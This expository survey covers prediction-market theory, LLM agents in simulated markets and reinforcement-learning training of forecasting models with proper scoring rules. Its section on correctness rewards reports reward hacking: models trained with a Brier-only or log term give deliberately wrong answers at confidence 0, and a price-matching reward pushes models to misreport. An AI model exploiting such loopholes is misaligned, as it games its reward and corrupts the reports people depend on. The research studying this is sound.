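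Traders with exponential utility stake the same amount however rich they are. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) shows that when such traders deal with an automated market maker, the price settles at a geometric mean of their beliefs. For two equally cautious traders who believe 0.9 and 0.5, that price is 0.75, while the arithmetic mean is 0.70. Winning money doesn't increase these traders' influence, so past accuracy can't improve the price. For political markets, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) weights beliefs by the dollars each trader commits, so an unrepresentative crowd matters only to the extent that its money is unrepresentative.

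### Wealth as Bayesian updating

Suppose two Kelly bettors have $50 each. Ann believes an event has probability 0.6 and Ben believes 0.4, so the price is 0.5. Ann bets 20% of her wealth, or $10, on yes, and Ben bets the same amount on no. If the event happens, Ann has $60 and Ben has $40.

Suppose an observer who doesn't bet starts out thinking that Ann and Ben are equally likely to have the right probability. After the event happens, Bayes' rule raises the observer's probability for Ann to $0.5\times0.6/0.5=0.6$, which equals her new share of the money. The next price is $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52$, which is also the observer's new forecast. After a second yes, Ann would have about $69 and the price would be 0.54. Neither bettor has changed their mind, so the price changes only because money moves from Ben to Ann.

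This holds for any number of Kelly bettors, because each one's wealth changes by the factors derived earlier, $p_i/q$ after a yes and $(1-p_i)/(1-q)$ after a no. Beygelzimer and colleagues use it to compare the price with the best trader in the market. Let $L$ be the price's total log penalty over a series of events (the log score with its sign reversed) and $L_i$ the total for trader $i$. The trader's final wealth is $w_ie^{L-L_i}$, and since nobody can own more than the whole $1,

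$$L\le L_i+\ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

With 100 equally rich traders, the price can therefore never fall more than $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, behind the best of them, which is less than 0.005 per event over 1,000 events. The bound applies to any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. But it assumes that every trader bets full Kelly and ignores their own effect on the price, and it doesn't ensure an accurate price if even the best trader forecasts poorly.

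Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and held random, fixed beliefs about the probability of an event. They bet on the event 150 times, and its true probability was 0.5. The price followed the event's observed frequency very closely. After 15 rounds, the event had happened 10 times, and the richest bettors were those who put its probability at about two thirds. Wealth was spread across the bettors' beliefs in the same way that a Bayesian with no initial opinion would spread probability across them after seeing the same outcomes.

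When the bettors staked only a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price kept fluctuating after the observed frequency had settled near 0.5. The price behaved like a frequency weighted toward recent events, in which an outcome from 17 rounds ago counted about half as much as the latest one. Wealth also stayed more evenly spread among the bettors. If bettors use different fractions, their influence on the price is proportional to their wealth times their fraction, so a bold bettor has more influence than an equally rich cautious one, whether or not the boldness is justified.

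In a mixed market, a Kelly bettor eventually dominates other bettors whose forecasts are equally good or worse. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the Kelly bettor may also end up with the money when the others forecast better but size their bets badly. Accumulated wealth therefore reflects both how accurate a bettor's beliefs are and how well the bettor sizes bets.

### The market-selection debate

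Economists have long debated whether markets drive out people with wrong beliefs. *Market Competition and Selection*, a survey by Blume and Easley (2007), traces the idea to the 1950s and quotes Paul Cootner, who wrote in 1964 that superior forecasters would accumulate wealth and so bring prices closer to the truth.

In Blume and Easley's 1992 model, if all traders save the same share of their wealth, those who maximize expected log wealth end up with everything. If no trader does this, the winners need not be the most accurate. A less accurate trader can grow richer faster in the running example, where the price is 0.5 and the true probability is 0.6. A trader who knows the true probability but values money by its square root stakes 38% of their wealth, and their log wealth grows by about 0.001 per bet. A Kelly bettor who wrongly believes the probability is 0.55 stakes 10%, and their log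 wealth grows by 0.015 per bet.

Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save. He found that among equally patient traders, those who predict accurately prosper and the others are driven out of the market. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the result to economies with complete markets, where people can trade contracts on every possible future. If the economy's total resources neither vanish nor grow without limit, whether a trader survives depends only on their patience and beliefs, not on their attitude to risk.

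The reason is that traders who can plan for every future keep exchanging contracts until no further exchange benefits both sides. For two traders, this implies that after any history of $T$ rounds

$$\frac{u_1'(c_1)}{u_2'(c_2)}=k\,\frac{\beta_2^T P_2}{\beta_1^T P_1}.$$

Here $c$ is what a trader consumes, $u'$ is the value to them of one more dollar, $\beta$ is their patience (the weight they put on the next round relative to this one), $P$ is the probability they gave in advance to everything that has happened, and $k$ is a constant. If trader 1 forecasts worse and is no more patient, the right-hand side grows without limit. An extra dollar therefore becomes enormously more valuable to trader 1 than to trader 2, which means trader 1 has almost nothing left. The result holds for any ordinary concave utility curve where the value of one more dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches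 zero.

Taking logarithms and dividing by $T$ shows that the survivor is the trader with the highest value of

$$\ln\beta+\text{average log score}.$$

A trader's long-run share of wealth then depends on both log score and saving, and a higher saving rate can outweigh better forecasts. Suppose the true probability is 0.6. A trader who knows this has $\beta=0.95$, and one who believes 0.5 has $\beta=0.98$. Relative to the second trader, the first gains 0.020 in log wealth per round from better forecasts but loses 0.031 from saving less, so the trader with the wrong belief eventually holds all the wealth.

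The two sets of results differ because traders in the later models plan over their whole future and adjust their stakes as they go. An AI agent with a fixed staking rule is closer to the 1992 model, in which bad staking can ruin an accurate forecaster.

Whether accurate traders survive depends on several other assumptions. If markets are incomplete, optimists can push an asset's price so high that accurate traders sensibly spend more now and save less, which eventually drives them out. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues showed in 1990 that traders with wrong beliefs can earn higher average returns by taking more risk, and in 1991 that overconfident traders can come to dominate. As Blume and Easley point out, high average returns don't guarantee survival, and the 1991 result assumes prices are set outside the model, so nobody can profit by trading against the overconfident. Risk attitude matters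 again in a growing economy, where *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) finds that the agent with lower effective risk aversion survives, though too much aggression can lead to extinction.

*On convergence of forecasts in prediction markets* (2024) gives a more encouraging result, which holds even if not every agent is sensible. If some agents use strategies that keep a share of the wealth whatever the others do, the market's forecasts converge to the true conditional expectations.

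### Wrong traders who survive

An accurate market price doesn't imply that the rich traders have accurate beliefs. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Kets, Pennock and colleagues (2014) simulated two traders betting on an event with a true probability of 0.6. One trader always believed the probability was 0.3, and the other always believed it was 0.8. With full Kelly stakes, the second trader took all the money and the price settled at 0.8. With stakes of 1% of the Kelly amount, both survived and the average price was about 0.6, which requires the trader who believed 0.3 to hold about 40% of the wealth.

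Small stakes protect the losing side because, as shown earlier, a fractional Kelly bettor acts on a blend of their own belief and the price. If the price nears 0.8, a trader who believes 0.3 and stakes a tenth of the Kelly amount bets as if they believed 0.75. That is closer to 0.6 than the price is, so their wealth grows. If the price nears 0.3, the other trader has the same advantage.

Bottazzi and Giachini (2019) proved that no more than two traders can survive in this model and that the average price generally differs from the true probability. This contradicts the conclusion of Kets and colleagues that the price matches the true probability when traders make very small bets, whatever the mix of beliefs around it. *Automated and Distributed Statistical Analysis of Economic Agent-Based Models* (2021) repeated the simulation with three traders and found that the error arose because discarding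 the first 90,000 rounds had not been enough to remove the influence of starting wealth. Bottazzi and Giachini also found support for a weaker claim, that when two traders remain, the average price approximates the true probability better than either trader's belief does, measured by information lost.

*The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes the same tension: once only the most accurate trader remains, the market loses any benefit from opposite errors cancelling out. Such errors are profitable only because no more accurate trader is present. In this model, a full Kelly bettor who knew the true probability would never lose wealth on average, so an agent that could change its belief would do best to move to 0.6 rather than seek out the opposite error.

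Shared beliefs can also be dangerous. In the model in *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015), rational investors all choose the same well-diversified portfolio, and one unforeseen shock wipes them all out, while some investors who picked a single asset at random survive. Copies of one AI model are an extreme case of traders who think alike.

### Ten copies of one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) ran a market of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer. Each agent began with $100 and carried its gains and losses across 50 questions. On each question, the agents took turns in random order for three rounds, trading with a logarithmic market maker ($b=100$). An agent saw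 the prices, chose an answer and stated its confidence $c$ in it. If $c$ was above the answer's price $q$, a program spent a fraction $c-q$ of the agent's wealth on that answer, up to 95%.

The agents mostly made the same mistakes. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Begin and colleagues convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters,

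$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents and $\rho$ is the correlation. Ten agents count as about 1.4, and no number of extra copies can raise this above $1/0.70$, or 1.43. The market chose the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, a difference within the margin of error. Markets of 5 to 40 agents did about equally well.

Persistent wealth probably could not have helped much, because the copies had the same skill. One became richer than another mainly through luck, and moving money between them added no new information to the price.

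Copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68 across four model families, compared with 0.40 for models from different families. Part of the similarity comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred answer in pairs of answers. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, DPO raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.75 while accuracy rose from 68% to 78%, and the model benefited less from being grouped with copies of itself.

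The experiment doesn't show what agents would do if they were rewarded for profit, because a fixed rule set their stakes and no reward from trading changed their behaviour. Because the agents were overconfident, their final wealth reflects this rule as well as their beliefs. They usually stated a confidence of 0.9 to 1 but were right only about 70% of the time. At a price of 0.5, a confidence of 0.9 led to a stake of 40%, which happens to be the Kelly stake for a belief of 0.7 at a fixed price. At a price of 0.8, the same agent kept buying, although an agent with a belief of 0.7 should have bet on the other answer. The misconceptions in TruthfulQA may also have inflated the correlations, since models can learn the same ones from similar training data.

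### Paying for evidence or for reports

Copies of evidence cause a similar problem to copies of a model. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this by simulating a "HyperMarket", in which learning agents trade and also carry out some of the market's functions. Each simulated world had up to 60 contracts on whether a dataset would be released within 12 days. Ten traders had strong AI agents to represent them, ten had weak ones, and ten traded slowly for themselves. A monitor looked for news about each contract. Each contract had an average of three independent sources, and other outlets repeated each source about twice without adding anything.

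When the market paid the monitor for every report, the monitor also posted repeats. Reviewers then had less time for each real source, and the market paid out on the wrong outcome for 2.22 contracts per world. Paying only for new evidence reduced this to 0.80. Chen, Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows largely from how they built the simulation. Their combined measure of the market's success, which adds up improvements in price accuracy and subtracts half a point for each wrong settlement, rose only from 2.62 to 2.71. Fewer wrong settlements alone would have added about 0.7, so the total improvement in price accuracy must have been smaller when the market paid only for new evidence.

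In six of the worlds, two Claude models from Anthropic read the news and gave probabilities. When the monitor was paid for new evidence, traders represented by Sonnet, the stronger model, earned 12.5 ± 2.6 more per episode than those represented by the smaller Haiku 4.5. When the monitor was paid per report, the difference was 2.9 ± 3.9, which is indistinguishable from zero. So whether better forecasting earns more money may depend on how the monitor is paid.

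The cause is unclear. When repeated reports were added, Haiku's Brier score on the last day hardly changed, from 0.151 to 0.150, and Sonnet's worsened slightly, from 0.139 to 0.145. These scores don't support the obvious explanation that weaker models count repeated reports as fresh evidence. The models gave their probabilities once, and the simulation reused them under every market design, so neither model learned from its profits.

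### Independence and contrarianism

When most traders share the same information, an agent with different information can earn money honestly. In the earlier logarithmic market, two traders each had a separate clue that was right 80% of the time, and the second to trade expected to make $13. If the second trader had only a copy of the first one's clue, the price would already reflect everything they knew, and they would make nothing. The $13 is therefore a reward for independent information, and a trader who trades only once earns it by reporting their true belief.

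A trader with independent evidence often agrees with the crowd. If the first clue points to yes, the price moves to 0.8. A second trader should then raise it to 0.94 if their own clue also points to yes, or lower it to 0.5 if it points to no. Two such clues agree 68% of the time, so a second trader who honestly follows their own clue usually pushes the price further in the same direction. A contrarian who has only a copy of the first clue but moves the price back to 0.5 loses $19 on average.

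Trading against the crowd can look contrarian, but sometimes it is an honest response to the evidence. Suppose two traders share one clue but treat their opinions as independent, and so push the price to 0.94 when the evidence supports only 0.8. A third trader who knows they share a clue can move the price back to 0.8 and expect to earn about $11, even without a clue of their own.

Honesty pays in these cases only because of the market maker's pricing. The linear bet described earlier would reward exaggeration instead.

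Rewarding agents directly for low correlation with one another would be a mistake, because noise and sabotage also lower correlation. When Begin and colleagues made their agents' answers much more random, the correlation fell to 0.21 and the effective number of forecasters rose to 3.4, but accuracy fell to 62%. Agents told to bet against the truth had a correlation of −0.33 with the honest ones, and a market with five of each was right only 59% of the time. Assigning the ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. A designer who wants independent information can instead reward each agent for how much its report improves the combined forecast's score. This rule gives nothing to a copy and, on average, penalizes noise.

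## Training experiments: models rewarded for calibrated forecasts

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the probability it believes. In training, however, a language model's forecast for each question is scored against a single yes-or-no outcome, so the model has to learn from a few thousand of these outcomes rather than from the average itself.

### A Brier reward on Polymarket questions

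In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each of 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions, they picked a random date when the question was still open and gave the model the question and news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned in writing and then stated a probability, and its reward was the negative Brier score. It saw each question only once, in chronological order, because on a second pass it could use outcomes it had already learned. A larger run added 100,000 questions that another language model had generated from sources such as news articles.

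The table gives the results on 1,265 later questions. For the trained model, the researchers combined seven forecasts per question.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| 14B model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training improved both accuracy and calibration, and the model overtook o1, which is probably ten to a hundred times its size. Some of the gain came from the extra questions and from combining forecasts, since a model trained on only the original 10,000 questions had a Brier score of 0.199 and an ECE of 0.067. The market price was still clearly better than every model. (The forecasts nevertheless made money in simulated bets, which a later section discusses.)

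The Brier reward depends only on the final probability, so it doesn't reward readable reasoning. In some runs the model began mixing Chinese with English or writing broken sentences. Turtel and colleagues therefore added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign-language passages and missing explanations. These penalties depend on the text and not on the probability, so the model still does best by reporting its honest probability.

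Newer models also improve with this reward. *Forecasting with RL*, a training recipe from the American AI company Thinking Machines, uses 1,024 prediction-market questions with the prices removed. On later questions, Qwen3.8-27B's Brier score fell from about 0.20 to 0.17, and GLM-5.3's fell from about 0.20 to 0.15. Always forecasting the training set's base rate would have scored 0.23. The recipe doesn't measure ECE, so the models may have become better calibrated, better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, or both.

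Better calibration doesn't guarantee useful forecasts. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches for its own evidence, again with a Brier reward and without access to the market price. Its ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.128, the lowest of any model they tested, and its Brier score of 0.254 beat the 0.256 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But always forecasting 0.5 would have scored 0.25, better than either model. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those that the market priced between 10 and 90 cents.

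### Five scoring rules for one model

In theory, a designer could choose any of the many strictly proper reward functions. Turtel and colleagues tested this in 2026, in the study of 965 news questions discussed in the first section. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b five times on the same 7,076 questions and changed only the reward.

The questions came from news between July 2024 and January 2026. One was whether the Trump administration would announce an end to its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 2026. For this question, the model received only articles published by 15 January, and the researchers took the answer from later articles. This procedure comes from *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) and lets researchers train on past events while hiding the outcomes from the model. The researchers here trained the model using GRPO without its division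 by the standard deviation, a change the next section covers.

Besides the Brier and log scores, the experiments used three less familiar rules. The spherical score is the probability given to the actual outcome, divided by $\sqrt{r^2+(1-r)^2}$, where $r$ is the reported probability. Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8) belong to a family of rules in which the designer chooses how much errors matter at each probability. Beta(2,8) gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) gives more weight to errors near one half.

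The same formula describes how all five rules reward small changes in a report. If the event happens, raising the report slightly increases the reward at the rate $(1-r)w(r)$. If it doesn't happen, the reward falls at the rate $r\,w(r)$. For an event with true probability $t$, the slope of the expected reward is therefore

$$t(1-r)w(r)-(1-t)\,r\,w(r)=w(r)(t-r).$$

The slope is zero at $r=t$ for any weight $w$, so every rule has the same ideal report. But the weight determines how strongly the rule corrects a wrong report. The weight is 2 everywhere for the Brier score and $1/(r(1-r))$ for the log score, so the log score corrects reports near 0 and 1 more strongly than equally wrong reports near 0.5.

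This difference would not matter with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. In a limited training run, all the forecasts depend on the same parameters, and a rule that puts most of its weight on one range of probabilities mainly improves forecasts in that range. After an outcome $y$, the slope is $w(r)(y-r)$, so a larger weight scales the signal and the noise equally and doesn't make an individual outcome more informative.

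The second column of the table gives each rule's weight at a forecast of 0.1 as a multiple of its weight at 0.5. The last column measures ranking as the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't.

| Reward | Weight at 0.1 relative to 0.5 | Brier score | Log score | ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 2.8 | 0.165 | −0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 1 | 0.165 | −0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
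| Spherical | 0.5 | 0.168 | −0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 12 | 0.168 | −0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.0008 | 0.173 | −0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| Untrained | – | 0.186 | −0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

All five rewards produced a statistically significant improvement over the untrained model's Brier score. Beta(8,8) improved calibration the least, probably because its weights make it hardly distinguish between low forecasts, and many good forecasts were low because only 28.5% of the test events happened. It penalizes reporting 0.2 when the true probability is 0.05 about a fiftieth as much as reporting 0.35 when the true probability is 0.5, although both reports are off by 0.15. Beta(2,8) distinguishes well between low forecasts, so it suits this set of questions but might do badly on one where most events happen.

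The smaller differences in the table are less reliable because each row comes from a single training run. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds each. The log-trained models had ECEs of 0.031, 0.034 and 0.063, a wider range than the table's gap between log and Brier. On average, the log reward gave a better ECE (0.043 against 0.066) and a slightly better Brier score (0.1651 against 0.1662), so training on a score doesn't necessarily give the best results on that score.

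The two rewards did differ consistently across seeds in the kind of error they reduced. The researchers used a statistical model to divide the improvement in the Brier score into three parts: less bias, meaning forecasts that are too high or too low overall; more information about the outcome; and less noise, meaning variation unrelated to the outcome. Under both rewards, the estimated improvement was about 10% of the untrained model's score, and about 6 of those 10 percentage points came from reducing bias. The rest came mostly from more information in the Brier-trained model and mostly from less noise in the log-trained model.

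Combining several answers partly cancels out noise, so it helps the noisier Brier-trained model more. Taking the median of five answers improved that model's Brier score from 0.165 to 0.161, while the log-trained model reached 0.163. The steadier log-trained model may be better for someone who acts on a single answer.

The model trained with the spherical reward wrote about 360 tokens (word fragments) per answer and the Beta(8,8) model about 2,700, so the rewards also led to different amounts of computation.

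Mantic, a company that builds forecasting systems, reports in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the log score, possibly because the Brier penalty has an upper limit. Turtel and colleagues limited forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the log penalty at about 6.9 and may explain why their models trained with the log score did well.

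### When the reward is for correct answers

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning models uses a simpler reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This encourages guessing, because a model with a 30% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.3 by guessing and 0 by answering "I don't know." The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so nothing in training reduces overconfidence.

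In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of these paragraphs from many training questions, so the model often lacked the evidence to be sure. After training with a reward for correctness alone, the model was right on 63% of the test questions but almost always stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1, which gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37.

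But the model was already overconfident before training. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.53 then, and fell because its accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. Results on six other question sets are clearer evidence that the reward harms calibration. Average accuracy on those sets hardly changed, while ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Constant high confidence can also look like good calibration by accident. On one of the six sets, the model stated its usual confidences of 85–100% and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

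The researchers' remedy was to subtract a Brier penalty for the stated confidence. If $c$ is the confidence and $y$ is now 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$y-(c-y)^2.$$

The first term doesn't depend on the confidence, so the best confidence is the true chance of being right, $p$. With this confidence, the average Brier penalty is $p(1-p)$, and the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be correct.

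With the added term, ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.03, and accuracy was about the same, at 62%. On the six other datasets, ECE was 0.21, less than half that of the correctness-only model but still high. On those datasets, the model also gave contradictory answers to the same question with confidences that added up to more than 1, so it had not learned fully coherent beliefs. The improvement was smaller for another model, Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.36 to 0.23.

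Asking a model to think about its uncertainty improved calibration much less than training it with the Brier term. The model trained for correctness still had an ECE of 0.34 when instructed to analyse its possible errors. The model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip that analysis.

Both terms are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, the expected reward for an honest confidence is $-p(1-p)$, which is highest when the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model can therefore get the maximum reward by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues tried this reward, accuracy fell to zero and calibration was perfect. Like the forecasters described earlier, the model could influence the event it was predicting, because it chose the answer. A model that forecasts elections or football matches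 can't influence the outcome this way.

Replacing the Brier term with the log score brings the problem back. The expected reward for an honest confidence is then

$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which has the slope $1+\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This is negative for $p$ below about 0.27, so a model with poor answers does better by making them worse. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns a reward of 0, and an honest attempt earns more only if its chance of success is above about 65%. Giving correct answers a larger bonus shrinks the range where this happens but can't eliminate it, because the slope of the log term has no lower limit as $p$ approaches zero. The Brier term avoids the problem because the advantage of being certainly wrong never exceeds the bonus for being right.

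An experiment with a simple guessing game confirmed this. A model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The prompt also allowed it to give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. Trained with the log term, the model soon gave the invalid answer almost every time. Trained with the Brier term, it made real predictions, was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

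On HotpotQA the log-trained model didn't exploit the loophole, and it reached 59.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.07. Honest answers can't always have earned the higher reward, since many questions must have had a chance of success below 65%. But the model would have had to discover the loophole itself, whereas the prompt in the guessing game described it.

### Learning from a single outcome

Single outcomes are a noisy measure of forecast quality. In the running example, where the true probability is 0.6, a forecast of 0.5 gets a better Brier score than the correct forecast 40% of the time. The experiments on news and market questions show that a model can still learn from such outcomes, but other experiments have failed.

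Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to estimate a team's chance of winning during National Football League games. When they scored each forecast by the game's result, calibration got worse. They attribute this to the randomness of the result, which pulled the model towards whatever had just happened. All the plays in a game also share one result, so even thousands of plays may contain few independent outcomes.

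Replacing the outcome with the share of past games that teams had won from a similar situation gave better results. If the true chance is 0.6, a single outcome coded as 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of 0.49, while the average of 100 independent outcomes has a standard deviation of 0.049. When trained this way to give a probability without written reasoning, the model matched the betting market's calibration and was better calibrated than a much stronger model without special training.

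However, a simple table of past results had the same Brier score as the model. The model had learned historical frequencies well, but the betting market still had a small advantage because it used live information about the game. The reward trains the model to ignore such information. If past results give a team a 60% chance of winning but its quarterback has just been injured, an honest forecast might be 40%, but the reward is still highest for a forecast of 60%. The method also needs many similar past cases, which don't exist for a question such as whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a ceasefire by March.

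Training on single outcomes also made the model's written reasoning incoherent. Singh and colleagues prevented this either by asking for the probability directly or by blocking the reward from changing the reasoning. As in the Polymarket experiment, the stated probability can fail to match the explanation, so the reasoning alone isn't enough to judge whether a forecast is honest.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, measured the effect of noise in the reward using school mathematics problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward compared the model's answer with the correct number. In another, the correct number was the percentage chance of a simulated event, and the reward depended on whether that event happened. After 512 examples, the model trained on exact answers was right about 75% of the time, while the one trained on random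 outcomes averaged 65%. A model rewarded only for correct formatting reached about 67%, so the model trained on random outcomes had learned nothing useful from them.

When Levy trained models on the outcomes of real questions, they ended up answering 50% to everything. Levy added a note in October 2026 that the outcome-based results are weakened by these runs' use of GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which other researchers have since shown to harm calibration. The mathematics test also used far fewer questions than the successful experiments, which used thousands. Together the studies suggest that models can learn from single outcomes but need more data and a suitable optimizer.

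### The market price as the target

A market price offers another way to avoid the noise, since it is available before the event and already resembles a probability. Levy therefore trained small models on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading, using the price as if it were the true probability. The models read a summary of the news and stated a forecast $r$, and for a price $q$ the reward was

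$$q\ln r+(1-q)\ln(1-r).$$

This is the log score averaged as if the price were correct, and it is highest at $r=q$. An agent that believes 0.6 but expects the price to be 0.5 therefore maximizes its reward by reporting 0.5. Reporting 0.6 would lower the reward by 0.02, even if 0.6 is exactly right. The reward trains the agent to defer to the price rather than to be contrarian, and gives it a reason to misreport whenever its belief differs from the price.

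Training moved the forecasts much closer to the prices. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's average reward rose from −1.66 to −0.42, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored −0.62. The small model was therefore better at guessing prices, but not necessarily at predicting events. Where prices are systematically wrong, a model trained this way learns the error. If a political contract costs 70 cents when its true probability is 83%, as in Le's illustration, the training rewards a forecast of 70%.

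*we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, a post on the blog Metal Ivy, describes another drawback its writer found when training models on Polymarket prices. The training quickly improved forecasts for heavily traded questions but carried over poorly to other kinds. The writer suspects that because popular questions attract a lot of online commentary, the model learns to find someone else's forecast instead of reasoning for itself. After switching to real outcomes and giving the model search tools, the writer saw larger gains, which had not levelled off by the end of training.

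When Afifi and colleagues let their models look up the market price, every model's forecasts moved close to it. Brier scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, compared with 0.189 for the price. Hiding the price worsened the scores by 0.04 to 0.075, several times the improvement from training. Following the price can be honest under a Brier reward, which, unlike a reward for matching the price, still rewards a model for using any evidence of its own.

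### Differences without a reward for difference

Mantic's experiment suggests that a model trained only on outcomes can learn to make distinctive forecasts. The company trained gpt-oss-120b on roughly 10,000 questions about whether an event would happen by a given date. Search agents gathered the evidence in advance, and the model used it to describe several scenarios and when each might lead to the event. The reward was the Brier score, with no bonus for disagreeing with a market or another model.

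Mantic tested the model on questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, using a log score rescaled so that always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Training raised the model's average score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The training questions ran to December 2025, several months after the tournament, so some of the improvement could come from facts the model learned about later events.

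Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 made similar forecasts, so combining them helped little. The trained model was about as accurate as they were but made different errors. Mantic found that the best combination of five forecasts on the tournament questions used two from its trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Removing the trained model hurt the combination more than removing any other model except Grok 4.

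The trained model earned 40% of the weight in the best combination, which random noise would not have done, so it must have contributed information that the others lacked, or at least errors that offset theirs. Part of the difference may come from its starting model, gpt-oss-120b, rather than from training, and choosing the weights on the test questions probably overstates their value. Even so, the experiment weakens the case for deliberately training a forecaster to disagree, as *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* proposed. A reward for honest forecasts produced a model whose errors differed from those of its competitors, and its stated probabilities were still its best estimates.

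## Training experiments: how the optimizer can undo an honest reward

Even when the reward is a proper score, a model learns from a number that the training algorithm computes from a few scored answers, rather than from the score itself. Standard GRPO computes this number in a way that can train the model to be overconfident, although the reward favors honest forecasts.

### One GRPO step

For each question, GRPO works as follows:

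1. The model answers the question several times, often between 4 and 16.
2. The reward function scores every answer. If the answers are forecasts, it scores them all against the same outcome.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The final number is the answer's advantage. Its sign and size determine whether training encourages or discourages the answer, and how strongly.

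Subtracting the mean does no harm here. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that with $G$ answers, it multiplies the average training signal by $(G-1)/G$ and leaves its direction unchanged. The division, however, changes the direction. The table adds the fourth step to the earlier example, in which a model forecast 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 for events that happen 60% of the time and received the Brier reward.

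| Forecast | Advantage if the event happens | Advantage if it doesn't | Average advantage | Average without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.11 | +0.92 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.6 | −0.20 | +0.47 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
| 0.9 | +1.31 | −1.39 | +0.23 | −0.06 |

Without the division, training favours the accurate forecast. With it, training favours 0.9.

The three rewards span a range of 0.24 when the event happens and 0.56 when it doesn't, because a forecast of 0.9 is then badly wrong. The division puts both cases on the same scale, so a confident miss is no longer penalized much more than a confident hit is rewarded.

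### The probability that training teaches

Let $t$ be the true probability and $S(r,y)$ the reward for a report $r$ when the outcome is $y$. Let $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ be the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards when the event happens, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ the same when it doesn't. For large groups, Bereket and Leskovec show that the average advantage of a report is approximately

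$$\frac{t}{\sigma_1}\bigl(S(r,1)-\mu_1\bigr)+\frac{1-t}{\sigma_0}\bigl(S(r,0)-\mu_0\bigr).$$

Without the two standard deviations, this would be the ordinary expected score minus the group's average. With them, each outcome's weight is its true probability divided by the spread of rewards under that outcome. A proper scoring rule teaches whatever probability the weights imply, so the model learns to report

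$$t'=\frac{t/\sigma_1}{t/\sigma_1+(1-t)/\sigma_0}.$$

In the table's example, $t'$ is about 0.79, which is closer to 0.9 than to 0.6.

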